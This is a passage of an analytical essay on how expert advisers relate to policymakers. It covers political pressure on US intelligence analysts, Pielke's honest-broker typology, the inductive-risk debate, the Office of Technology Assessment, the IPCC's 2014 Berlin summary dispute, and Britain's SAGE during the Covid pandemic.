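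The removal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director in August 2025, which Curlee attributes to the agency's damage assessment of the Iran strikes, supports the same conclusion. Few kinds of analysis are further from policy advice than a damage assessment, since the president has already made the decision and the strikes are over. These officials were at risk because they contradicted a claim the president had made in public. An analyst who never recommends policy still runs that risk unless they avoid the subject altogether.

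An official can even use the ban on advocacy against analysts. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 older papers, as International Business Times UK's *CIA Bias* reported. They included a 2021 paper on women's role in white extremist recruitment and a 2020 paper on contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. The CIA justified the decision in Directive 203's own language, saying that analysis must be independent of any audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined the paper on extremist women and thought its analysis strong. Some of the other papers may have been poor, but the rule can do little to restrain a director who both interprets and enforces it.

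The other safeguards had mixed results. Recording dissent worked well because it gave officials both the FBI's view and the reasons most agencies rejected it. But it protects a minority of analysts from the majority, so it didn't help when the majority needed protection from their boss. Tenure failed because Gabbard could remove the council's leaders at once. Curlee wants Congress to require written notice of such removals and an independent review by the ombuds.

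The ombuds would need more independence to carry out that review, because the post reports to the leadership it would be reviewing. Curlee calls it "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". Neither she nor Savage and colleagues describe the ombuds intervening over the Venezuela assessment. The CIA ombudsman's survey has had a more modest use, measuring how much pressure analysts feel.

Congress learned what had happened but did not act on it. The Senate intelligence committee received copies of Joe Kent's emails on May 21, 2025. Ten weeks later the Senate confirmed him as head of the National Counterterrorism Center by 52 votes to 44, according to Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent* (2025). Gabbard's office could also withhold intelligence reports from the committees. Banco and Landay found that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving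 them after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

An adviser whose job depends on the official is independent only to the extent that other people can see the advice and impose consequences for punishing the adviser. Collins could refuse to change the judgment, but judges, reporters and senators could compare it with the president's claim only because of the leak and the public release. Just Security proposes requiring officials to disclose significant late changes to major assessments and to preserve the wording from before political appointees edited it. Such a record would have shown Congress what Joe Kent changed without a leak of his emails. It would matter even more for an adviser whose instructions the official could rewrite, such as an AI system, because the official could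 get a different answer without dismissing the adviser.

This protection is slow and depends on who holds power. The Republican majority in Congress gave the firings little scrutiny. Himes becomes chairman of the House intelligence committee in January 2027, twenty months after Collins and Langan-Riekhof lost their posts. He plans to investigate the firings and whether analysts have censored themselves.

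## Honest brokers and issue advocates in science advice

Scientists who advise governments, like intelligence analysts, have to decide whether to stop at the facts. Few work under a rule like Directive 203, so the decision is often their own. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the science-policy scholar Roger Pielke described four roles they can take. Unlike Sherman Kent, he allows experts to recommend a policy if they do it openly, but he most wants advisers who lay out the options.

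### Four answers to a visitor

Pielke asks readers to imagine a visitor from out of town who wants advice on where to eat. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, retells the example in her review of the book for American Scientist (2008). A pure scientist would tell the visitor what makes up a healthy diet. A science arbiter would act like a hotel concierge and answer whatever the visitor asked. An issue advocate would try to send the visitor to one particular restaurant, and an honest broker would describe every restaurant in town and let the visitor choose.

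*Making sense of science in policy and politics* defines issue advocacy as an effort to reduce the available choices, often to one. An honest broker clarifies the choices and sometimes adds to them, including options nobody had thought of. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites such as Expedia, which "tell us what we could do, not what we should do". He does not discuss there how such a site should decide which flight to list first. He doubts that the pure scientist exists, since anyone who pays for research expects some use from it.

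Pielke derives the roles by combining positions from two disagreements, one about science and one about democracy. In the linear model of science, people have to agree on the facts before they can act, and the facts sometimes compel a policy. In the stakeholder model, the people who will use research should have some say in how scientists produce it. Pielke names the two sides of the disagreement about democracy after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.

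| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: experts serve competing interest groups | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: experts clarify choices for those who decide | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

An intelligence analyst who follows Kent is closest to the science arbiter, because both answer officials' questions and neither has to raise alternatives. In the Tarvian example, the arbiter gives the first three of the five levels of advice. The honest broker also gives the fourth, a comparison of options, which Kent allowed analysts to provide only on request. An honest broker would have compared invading Iraq with continued inspections without being asked.

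### Tornadoes, abortion and stealth advocacy

Which role fits depends largely on whether people already agree about what they want. Pielke imagines fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to live, so they will probably agree once they know where the tornado is and how fast it is moving. He then imagines the same people deciding whether to permit abortion in their community, and no amount of research would bring them to agree. A science arbiter can be enough for the first question. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) explains that when values conflict and uncertainty is high, Pielke leaves scientists a choice between advocacy and honest brokering.

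Many decisions raise both kinds of question. In June 2025, how soon Iran could build a bomb was a tornado question, which evidence could help answer, while how much risk of a bomb would justify a war was an abortion question, which depended on people's values.

Pielke thinks only some disputes need a broker. When advocacy groups together cover the range of options, officials can listen to all of them. Brokers are more useful when politics is deadlocked or the subject is very specialized. He also thinks one person can rarely do the job on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows enough. He would give it to committees, preferably authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers.

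Pielke's one firm prohibition is on stealth issue advocacy, his term for experts claiming to report only the science while using its authority to promote a policy. One of his examples is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg questioned much environmental pessimism. *Scientific American* published a series of attacks on it under a heading that began "Science Defends Itself". In *Devaluing Science*, the law professor Jonathan Adler (2007) quotes Pielke's reply that the critics were defending a political perspective, but that admitting this in the heading would have given them far less authority. Lomborg had also presented his book as a neutral examination of trends, so both sides were arguing about policy in the language of statistics.

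Pielke saw the same thing in the case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration wanted to act on the possibility that Saddam had dangerous weapons, and it could have argued openly about how much risk to tolerate. Instead, it argued that the weapons were there, which in Pielke's words "transformed intelligence into a form of advocacy".

Pielke (2007) is much kinder to open advocates. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the book's closing chapter, he grants them "a noble role in any democracy", although he worries that they are crowding out the brokers. Kent would not have let his analysts advocate even openly, but a university scientist can join a campaign like any other citizen.

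Adler thinks Pielke puts too much of the blame on scientists. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant once the agency finds that it endangers public health. In the 1970s this forced the agency to work on lead from smelters and factories, although experts understood that the greater danger came from cars. Such a law gives everyone who wants or fears the regulation a reason to fight over the science. The Alien Enemies Act had a similar effect on the Venezuela assessment, because the legal case for deportations depended partly on who commanded a gang. Advisers in that position cannot stay out of politics by making no recommendation, since Congress has already attached a policy to their finding.

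### Rudner, Jeffrey and the vaccine

Pielke's arbiter is supposed to be able to answer a factual question without taking a position on values. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued half a century earlier that no scientist can. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
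3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgment, so scientists make ethical judgments as scientists.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want much better evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

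Rudner foresaw the objection that a scientist could report only how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was strong enough.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection anyway. He agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses have to make value judgments, and concluded that accepting hypotheses is not their job. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis that the batch is clean whether a physician will give it to children or a veterinarian will give it to pet monkeys, and the two uses require different degrees of certainty.

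An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the laboratory puts the chance of live virus at 3 percent. Using a contaminated lot would do 1,000 units of harm if the patients are children and 100 if they are monkeys, and waiting for another lot would do 10 in either case.

| User | Expected loss from using the lot | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 3% × 1,000 = 30 | 10 | Wait |
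| Veterinarian | 3% × 100 = 3 | 10 | Use the lot |

The physician's decision threshold is 1 percent and the veterinarian's is 10 percent. Simply calling the lot safe would mislead the physician, while calling it unsafe would make the veterinarian wait needlessly. If the scientists report the figure of 3 percent, each can apply their own threshold.

Jeffrey acknowledged that philosophers had no satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, that using one would be hard in practice, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without their probabilities. He replied to Rudner's regress that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. His discussion of betting suggests what he meant. Someone who offers odds of four to one that the ice on a lake will hold expresses a degree of belief without first settling on a theory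 about it. Jeffrey still counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view.

### Where the probability comes from

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas shifted the argument to the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists gave rats three different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of experts evaluated the same slides and reached different counts of how many rats had liver cancer. In the last review, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they decided by majority vote.

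A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancer will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous and so risks needless regulation, while one who counts them as harmless risks leaving the public exposed. Industry paid for the last review, which found less cancer, and Maine used it to weaken its water standards. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences should consider them when classifying doubtful slides. Scientists face similar choices about methods and background assumptions, such as whether a chemical has a dose below which it causes no cancer.

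Suppose the 3 percent in the vaccine example came from 1,000 earlier lots made in the same way. Five clearly contained live virus, and another 25 gave readings that experts could classify either way. The 3 percent figure counts the doubtful lots as contaminated. If the laboratory counts them as clean, the figure drops to 0.5 percent, and the physician's expected loss from using the vaccine falls from 30 to 5, which is less than the loss from waiting. The laboratory's choice therefore reverses the physician's decision, and a report with only one figure would not reveal this.

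Douglas notes that scientists cannot always estimate the uncertainty in each choice and carry it through to the final result. Studies of rare cancers, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and nobody knows how often. Even when scientists can make an estimate, she argues, somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, which brings back Rudner's regress. Giving officials the raw data would not solve the problem, because few of them can interpret it.

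In the vaccine case, though, the scientists could apply Jeffrey's method one step earlier by reporting both figures and explaining that the difference depends on the doubtful lots. This works for one or two choices, but a study with ten choices, each with two defensible answers, has 1,024 possible versions of its result, and somebody has to decide which few an official should see.

Officials may also require answers in a form that forces a choice. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument as he stated it. But she argues that policy advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Under Directive 203, for example, an analyst who thinks the chance of a coup is somewhere between 50 and 60 percent has to choose between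 "roughly even chance" and "likely", and an official may react quite differently to each.

Philosophers have moved toward Douglas's view. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in the field toward giving values from outside science more influence on every phase of research, although Hatchwell offers a new defense of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Jeffrey's reply holds up best as advice about the last step, reporting the conclusion. An adviser who can give a probability should give it, because a verdict of "safe" imposes the adviser's threshold on someone else's decision. The probability may still depend on someone's values.

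Douglas's argument does not excuse slant, either. She distinguishes values from evidence, and wishing dioxin were harmless is not evidence that it is. Her pathologist is resolving a real ambiguity, unlike an analyst who believes a threat is 22 percent likely and writes 18 to prevent a strike. But that analyst could also reach 18 in a way that looks honest, by applying a strict standard to every doubtful report that pointed to a threat. A reader can detect this only if the analyst explains how they treated doubtful reports and what the estimate would have been if they had treated them differently.

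### A unicorn, and a thoughtful partisan

Jasanoff raised a related objection to Pielke. Scholars in her field had found that values influence how scientists collect and classify information, and she thought those choices should be open to democratic scrutiny. An adviser who offered a full range of policies but based them all on a single unexamined account of the facts would not allow that scrutiny. She wanted advisers to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives and to disclose the limits of what they know.

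She also thought that the line between tornado questions and abortion questions moves. People once treated burning carbon as a matter of lifestyle, and climate science has made it look much more like a tornado question. Widening the choice is not always helpful either. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research, chaired by Mary Warnock, proposed letting scientists experiment on human embryos only up to fourteen days old. This limit narrowed the options and helped to calm a bitter dispute. Pielke's definitions would make the commission an issue advocate, which seems the wrong name for a body that gave the government the recommendation it had asked for.

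In Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Bruce Smith doubted that the honest broker exists, calling someone with no agenda, institutional interest or prior values "a unicorn". He recalled asking the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee, at a 2003 conference, whom they turned to most for scientific advice. Both said their favorite lobbyist. They explained that lobbyists were quick, knew what Congress needed and presented both sides fairly, because an inaccurate lobbyist would lose his reputation. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that an adviser with a known interest can be useful if the official can check the advice and punish bad advice by not calling again.

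Dotson proposes an alternative drawn from Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist. Lindblom thought no analyst had the time, information or neutrality to say what the public interest required. He preferred a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving particular interests. Unlike an issue advocate, who tries to win the argument, the thoughtful partisan uses analysis to help opposing groups reach a deal they can accept.

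Dotson's model is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, which could tempt them to hide their use or switch to lesser-known chemicals that are equally harmful. The institute helps them find safer, affordable substitutes, and its scientists don't first have to prove exactly how dangerous each chemical is. Some firms that had been opponents became supporters of safer chemicals. Dotson concedes that this approach usually brings gradual change. It also needs several parties who can bargain, but a president deciding overnight whether to bomb a nuclear site may hear from only one partisan.

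Pielke answers some of these objections. He writes that his roles are ideal types and that a good system needs all four. He also says that a commitment to clarifying the options is what matters, and that people get caught up on the word "honest". This partly answers Smith's objection, because a committee can commit to clarifying the options even if each of its members has an agenda. When a reviewer of his draft complained that scholars already knew the faults of the linear model, Pielke replied that working scientists did not, and that he was writing for them. He answers Jasanoff's main point less well. A committee with varied members may expose the value judgments inside a factual finding, but only if its members disagree about them.

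### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress ran something close to an honest broker for more than two decades. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because the president's agencies had most of the government's technical experts. Representative Chuck Mosher said during the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its major reports typically set out several options for Congress and what each would involve, without choosing one.

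The office developed this neutrality over time. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), one early director took it in a direction Congress disliked and lasted less than a year. His successor, John Gibbons, worked to keep it out of controversy. In 1991, a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution reported that both parties found the office highly credible, largely because it avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues".

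The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, explains experts' strategies by the structure of the institutions they serve. An adviser with one boss may gain by taking the boss's side. The Office of Technology Assessment had a governing board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. Taking a side would have offended half the board. On this account, neutrality was the safest course for the staff and did not require unusual virtue. Michael Collins of the National Intelligence Council had no such protection, since a single Director could dismiss him.

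The office angered people even though it stayed neutral about policy. In the 1980s its analysts found little assurance that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles, would protect the country. The history site Bunk describes that assessment as a "splash of cold water" for the program's supporters. It also quotes the journalist Donald Lambro, who had called the office's studies "frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". An assessment that a weapon will probably not work is a factual judgment, but it clearly helps the weapon's opponents.

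In 1995 a new Republican majority that was cutting the size of government ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. Opponents argued mainly that the office duplicated the work of other organizations, and some also complained of bias and slow studies. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes an office known for "bold pronouncements" and attributes its closure to a political grudge. Bimber, in a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, instead attributes the closure to the office's weak position, because Congress had never formalized its contribution as well as it had those of its sister agencies.

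Bimber's explanation fits the case of the Congressional Budget Office, which also makes no policy recommendations but survived the same Congress. The law requires the budget office to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, so members cannot easily do without it, but they could ignore a study of missile defense by the Office of Technology Assessment. That office had won respect in both parties by not recommending policy, but too few members needed its work enough to save it.

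Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over much of the work. But some members seem to want more than options. According to the American Institute of Physics, a review that Congress commissioned found demand for more access to experts who would give personal advice and, if a member wanted them, "firm recommendations".

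### The climate panel in Berlin

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the kind of large, authoritative committee to which Pielke would give the job of honest broker. The United Nations' weather and environment agencies set it up in 1988 to assess published research on climate change. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Scientists write the main reports, but governments approve each *Summary for Policymakers* line by line, and approval requires consensus.

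Government representatives from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve an IPCC summary on ways of limiting emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the scientists in charge, compared the authors to mapmakers and the officials to navigators who choose the route. Saudi Arabia, supported by China, wanted the text to state that the authors recommended no particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because the panel never prescribes policy. The approved text, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2014), describes options but "does not recommend any particular option for mitigation".

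Some graphs caused far more trouble than that sentence. They divided countries into four groups by income, using the World Bank's categories, and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions from rich countries had begun to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had grown rapidly. Governments expected to negotiate a new climate treaty in Paris the following year. Developing countries feared that the graphs would let industrialized countries "reframe the discussion" of who should bear the burden, according to news reports quoted in The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*.

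A smaller group of delegates argued about the categories for three days. The authors said income explained emissions better than any other single indicator they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely. Objectors replied that a country's present income leaves out its history, and that sorting countries by income at one point in time biases the result. Some preferred the treaty's division between industrialized countries and the rest. The authors thought this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. They offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except a footnote, but several governments refused.

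Governments deleted the figures early on Saturday morning. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and one of the authors, put the time at 4:15 a.m., as King reports in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. Broome blamed a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, and wrote that other governments strongly opposed the deletion but could not stop it without a consensus. The governments also cut nearly three-quarters of a section on international cooperation, according to its co-author Robert Stavins of Harvard, who called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them", as quoted by Howard (2014) in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*.

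The governments in this dispute fought over how to group countries, not over a recommendation. That is a choice of category like those Douglas describes. Grouping by current income drew attention to China's growth, while grouping by historical responsibility would have drawn attention to America's past. The objectors therefore had a point, but an honest broker would have responded by printing both groupings. The deletion left readers of the summary with neither. American intelligence agencies, which also work by consensus, would probably have printed the majority's graph with a note on who disagreed and why, as they did when the FBI disagreed over Venezuela.

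The governments did not change the science in the full report. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) points out that the income figures stayed there. Edenhofer thought the approved summary was still scientifically credible, and another author, Yacob Mulugetta, considered it fairly balanced. But many officials read only the summary, so governments fight over it.

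The authors drew different lessons. David Victor of the University of California, San Diego, would have liked a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. Navroz Dubash and several colleagues wanted the two groups to talk more and earlier, and thought governmental approval was worth keeping because it gives the summaries more weight than other technical reports. Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, since almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts gave any sign of the fight to come. Both descriptions of the approval process are accurate, which is a problem for Pielke because he wants brokers to have good connections to policymakers, and in Berlin those connections gave the policymakers a veto.

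Philosophers have also used the panel to argue about Jeffrey's reply, because the panel's authors state how confident they are in each finding. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* responds to the philosopher Gregor Betz, who had taken this practice as proof that scientists can inform policy without relying on moral or political values. The paper argues that the panel still has to translate its claims for its readers. The Berlin dispute gives Betz little support, because the graphs required a choice of categories however carefully the authors stated their uncertainty.

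Edenhofer and a colleague, Jan Minx, suggested that future reports address policy questions more directly and show how they look from different viewpoints. That would bring the panel closer to Pielke's honest broker. Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and another of the authors, liked the idea but cautioned that "any diplomat can veto any sentence". Piers Forster, a climate scientist at Leeds, advised anyone who wanted the missing figures to read the longer Technical Summary, which governments do not edit line by line.

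## Britain's science advisers in the 2020 pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) works under a rule much like the one for American intelligence analysts. SAGE tells ministers what scientists know about an emergency, and ministers decide what to do. In March 2020, its modellers were slow to examine a lockdown because they doubted that ministers would accept one. That September, SAGE put a short lockdown first in a list of measures, and ministers rejected it.

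### SAGE and its chairs

SAGE has no permanent members. In an emergency, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser brings together suitable experts from universities, industry and government. The Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* explains that they give a single account of the science to the cabinet and COBR, the committee that directs the government's response. Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic, was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023. He co-chaired SAGE throughout the pandemic with Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist and England's Chief Medical Officer.

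A public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a retired judge, later examined how the arrangement worked. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counts 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, most of them unpaid. SAGE gave advice "limited to scientific matters" and did not make or carry out policy.

SAGE communicated with ministers through Vallance and Whitty. Officials could attend its meetings as observers, but little information came back. John Edmunds, a disease modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine who advised through SAGE, told the inquiry that both men were "scrupulous about not reporting back" what ministers had discussed. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also meant they didn't know what ministers were trying to achieve or what had happened to their advice. James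 Rubin, who chaired the behavioral science group, said the advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole".

SAGE gave its official advice as minutes recording a consensus. The minutes left out minority views, whereas American intelligence estimates include dissents. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, thought that giving policymakers a single view would steer them toward one set of policies. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask Vallance or Whitty which to believe, and end up relying on one person's view.

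Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam, and Vallance's private notes contain evidence for Van-Tam's view of the prime minister. Vallance wrote that Boris Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" by one discussion and could not grasp the idea of doubling times. But a short note on who disagreed and why would not have required Johnson to settle the argument. When the FBI dissented over Venezuela, the American agencies recorded its dissent and the reasons for it in half a page.

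### March 2020: the option nobody had modelled in detail

Until the middle of March, the plan was to slow the epidemic with limited measures and have a manageable wave over the summer. Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the virus that precisely, and key advisers admitted underestimating how fast it spread, the BBC reported. Even small errors about speed matter, because a week's delay slightly more than doubles infections if they double every six days, but multiplies them by five if they double every three.

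SAGE's advice changed within days, according to its minutes. On March 13 it agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would lead to a second peak. Three days later it advised that there was clear evidence for more social distancing as soon as possible, and on March 18 it supported closing schools nationally. The minutes up to March 23, the day Johnson announced a lockdown, contain no recommendation to order people to stay at home.

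*SAGE advice and political decision-making*, a study of these minutes in the journal *Social Studies of Science*, examines the assumptions and working practices behind the advice as well as what the scientists knew. Edmunds described one such assumption to the inquiry, saying that the modelling group had been "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail" because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable.

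Ministers had not ruled out a lockdown. Hallett found that they had given the advisers no clear objectives or "red lines", and that the modellers had therefore been conservative about which measures they studied. The scientists were supposed to leave politics to ministers, but they had to guess what was politically acceptable, and their guess influenced which evidence ministers received. Sherman Kent had warned that analysts need guidance from officials for much the same reason.

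Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published the best-known projection on March 16. The team estimated that about half a million people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything. This figure got most of the attention. The team also estimated that limited measures of the kind the government was planning would still lead to about 250,000 deaths and overwhelm intensive care. That estimate mattered more for the decision because nobody was proposing to do nothing. Much stricter measures, the team projected, might keep deaths in the tens of thousands.

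Modellers from Imperial and the London School had presented findings similar to the 250,000 figure at a SAGE meeting on March 3, with government officials present, but the main decision-makers did not fully take them in until the weekend of March 14 and 15. The projection therefore changed policy mainly by showing that the existing plan would fail, and it had begun to do so before the public saw it.

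Ferguson's team also exceeded SAGE's remit. They concluded that suppressing the epidemic was the only viable strategy, although they had not considered the economic or ethical consequences. By calling it the only viable strategy, they assumed that the government's goal was to keep hospitals from collapsing. Few people noticed that the scientists had supplied this goal, because most people shared it.

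The government introduced advisory restrictions on March 16 and a mandatory lockdown on March 23 (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing the findings, Hallett accepted that by then no government could have ignored the advice or the number of deaths it envisaged. She also said a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the inquiry thought voluntary steps before March 16 might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

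The 23,000 figure is an estimate of what would have happened if events had gone differently, so nobody can check it directly. If it is roughly right, ministers do not bear all the blame for that week, because SAGE itself called for faster action only on March 16. The advisers could have helped without recommending a lockdown by estimating the deaths under a lockdown and under the milder measures, if each began immediately or a week later. This would have shown ministers how many more people might die if they waited a week.

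### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Vallance thought they meant to show that they were listening to the evidence. But the phrase also implied that the evidence alone had determined their decisions. Anyone who objected to closing schools therefore seemed to be arguing with scientists, even though ministers had also considered the economy, public opinion and what the police could enforce.

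Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert on government decision-making, said ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. The press conferences strengthened the impression. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group and later succeeded Vallance, pointed out that science advisers stood beside the ministers while nobody represented the other evidence. Johnson told the inquiry he had seen the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on February 28, more than two weeks before the press conferences began.

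The public could not check what the science was. The government began publishing some SAGE papers on March 20 but withheld the minutes until May 29. It never published the economic advice in the same way, which made science look like the only thing ministers had considered. Hallett concluded that the phrase had obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists "had dictated the path they should follow".

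Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected this criticism. He said scientists had given advice and politicians had considered it before deciding. That may well describe what happened in private, but people who heard only the slogan would have thought otherwise. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, explained it better in April 2020, when she told the public that science would never be exact and that her government would also have to make careful judgments.

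Advisers were abused for decisions they had not made. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Hallett thinks the slogan may have contributed to the abuse. That is plausible but hard to prove, since anyone who appeared on television to explain a lockdown was likely to become a target. Either way, keeping to the evidence did not protect the advisers when the public believed they were in charge.

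### September 2020: the circuit-breaker

By September infections were rising again. On September 20 Johnson held a meeting with scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford, and with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE drew up a shortlist of measures to consider introducing immediately:

- a "circuit-breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections down
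- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on mixing with other households at home
- the closure of all bars, restaurants, cafés, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressing
- online teaching at universities and colleges unless meeting in person was essential

SAGE advised that reversing the rise would take a package of such measures, and that policymakers would also need to weigh the economic and other harms. The advice came close to a recommendation, especially because it included the word "immediately". But if the government's goal was to reverse the rise, SAGE was only reporting what that would take. Without a stated goal, ministers could read it as either evidence or advocacy.

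A circuit-breaker, or short lockdown, can delay the growth of infections by longer than it lasts. Suppose there are 10,000 new infections a day and the number doubles every two weeks. With no new measures, it reaches 20,000 after two weeks. If a two-week circuit-breaker instead halves the number to 5,000 and growth then resumes, it takes another four weeks to reach 20,000. The two-week lockdown has therefore delayed that level by four weeks.

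Whether a circuit-breaker is worthwhile depends on how the government uses the time it gains. It might improve contact tracing, or get closer to a vaccine. If it has no such plan, it may need another circuit-breaker soon after. Johnson made this objection in late October, when he asked what "smashing up the economy" would achieve if nobody knew how often they would have to do it.

The Treasury could not give him a good answer. A brief for the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, before a ministerial meeting in September advised him to "push back strongly" against a circuit-breaker and called its economic effects "catastrophic". It did not analyze how the economy would fare without one, even though a larger epidemic would also keep customers at home and workers off sick. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that there had been too much uncertainty to model the alternative.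 There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, so nobody had properly estimated the economic costs of the health measures on ministers' list.

On September 22 the government asked people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m., but it did not adopt the rest of the shortlist. Ministers were entitled to refuse, and in that sense the division of labor worked. But the public did not learn of the list until October 12, hours after Johnson had announced a system of local restrictions. SAGE's papers normally came out within two weeks, with an exception for those still "under active policy consideration", so ministers could hold back the advice people most needed to judge a current decision.

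On the day Johnson announced the local restrictions, Whitty stood beside him and said publicly that he was not confident the basic measures in the highest tier would be enough. His forecast counted against the policy, but he did not say what the policy should be. It was still Johnson's job to explain why the government had chosen those measures.

At the end of October the government decided on a second national lockdown in England, and justified it partly with the modellers' draft worst-case scenarios, which showed how bad things could realistically get without countermeasures. When the government took countermeasures and deaths did not reach the levels in the scenarios, newspapers and some politicians accused the modellers of a failed prediction. Hallett reports that Whitty said the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions".

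### Independent SAGE

In the spring of 2020, David King, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, set up Independent SAGE, a rival group that openly recommended policies. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London who also served on SAGE's behavioral group, said the main reason was the secrecy about SAGE's membership and advice. Independent SAGE held public briefings and published reports. In May it advised against reopening English schools on June 1, and in July it urged the government to aim to eliminate the virus from the country.

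In Pielke's terms, these scientists were issue advocates, but not stealth ones, because they openly said what they wanted. Michie's two roles show that one person can recommend policies in one setting and refrain in another, although listeners may confuse the two. Because of the group's name, a viewer who heard that "SAGE scientists" opposed reopening schools might easily have thought that the government had rejected its own advisers.

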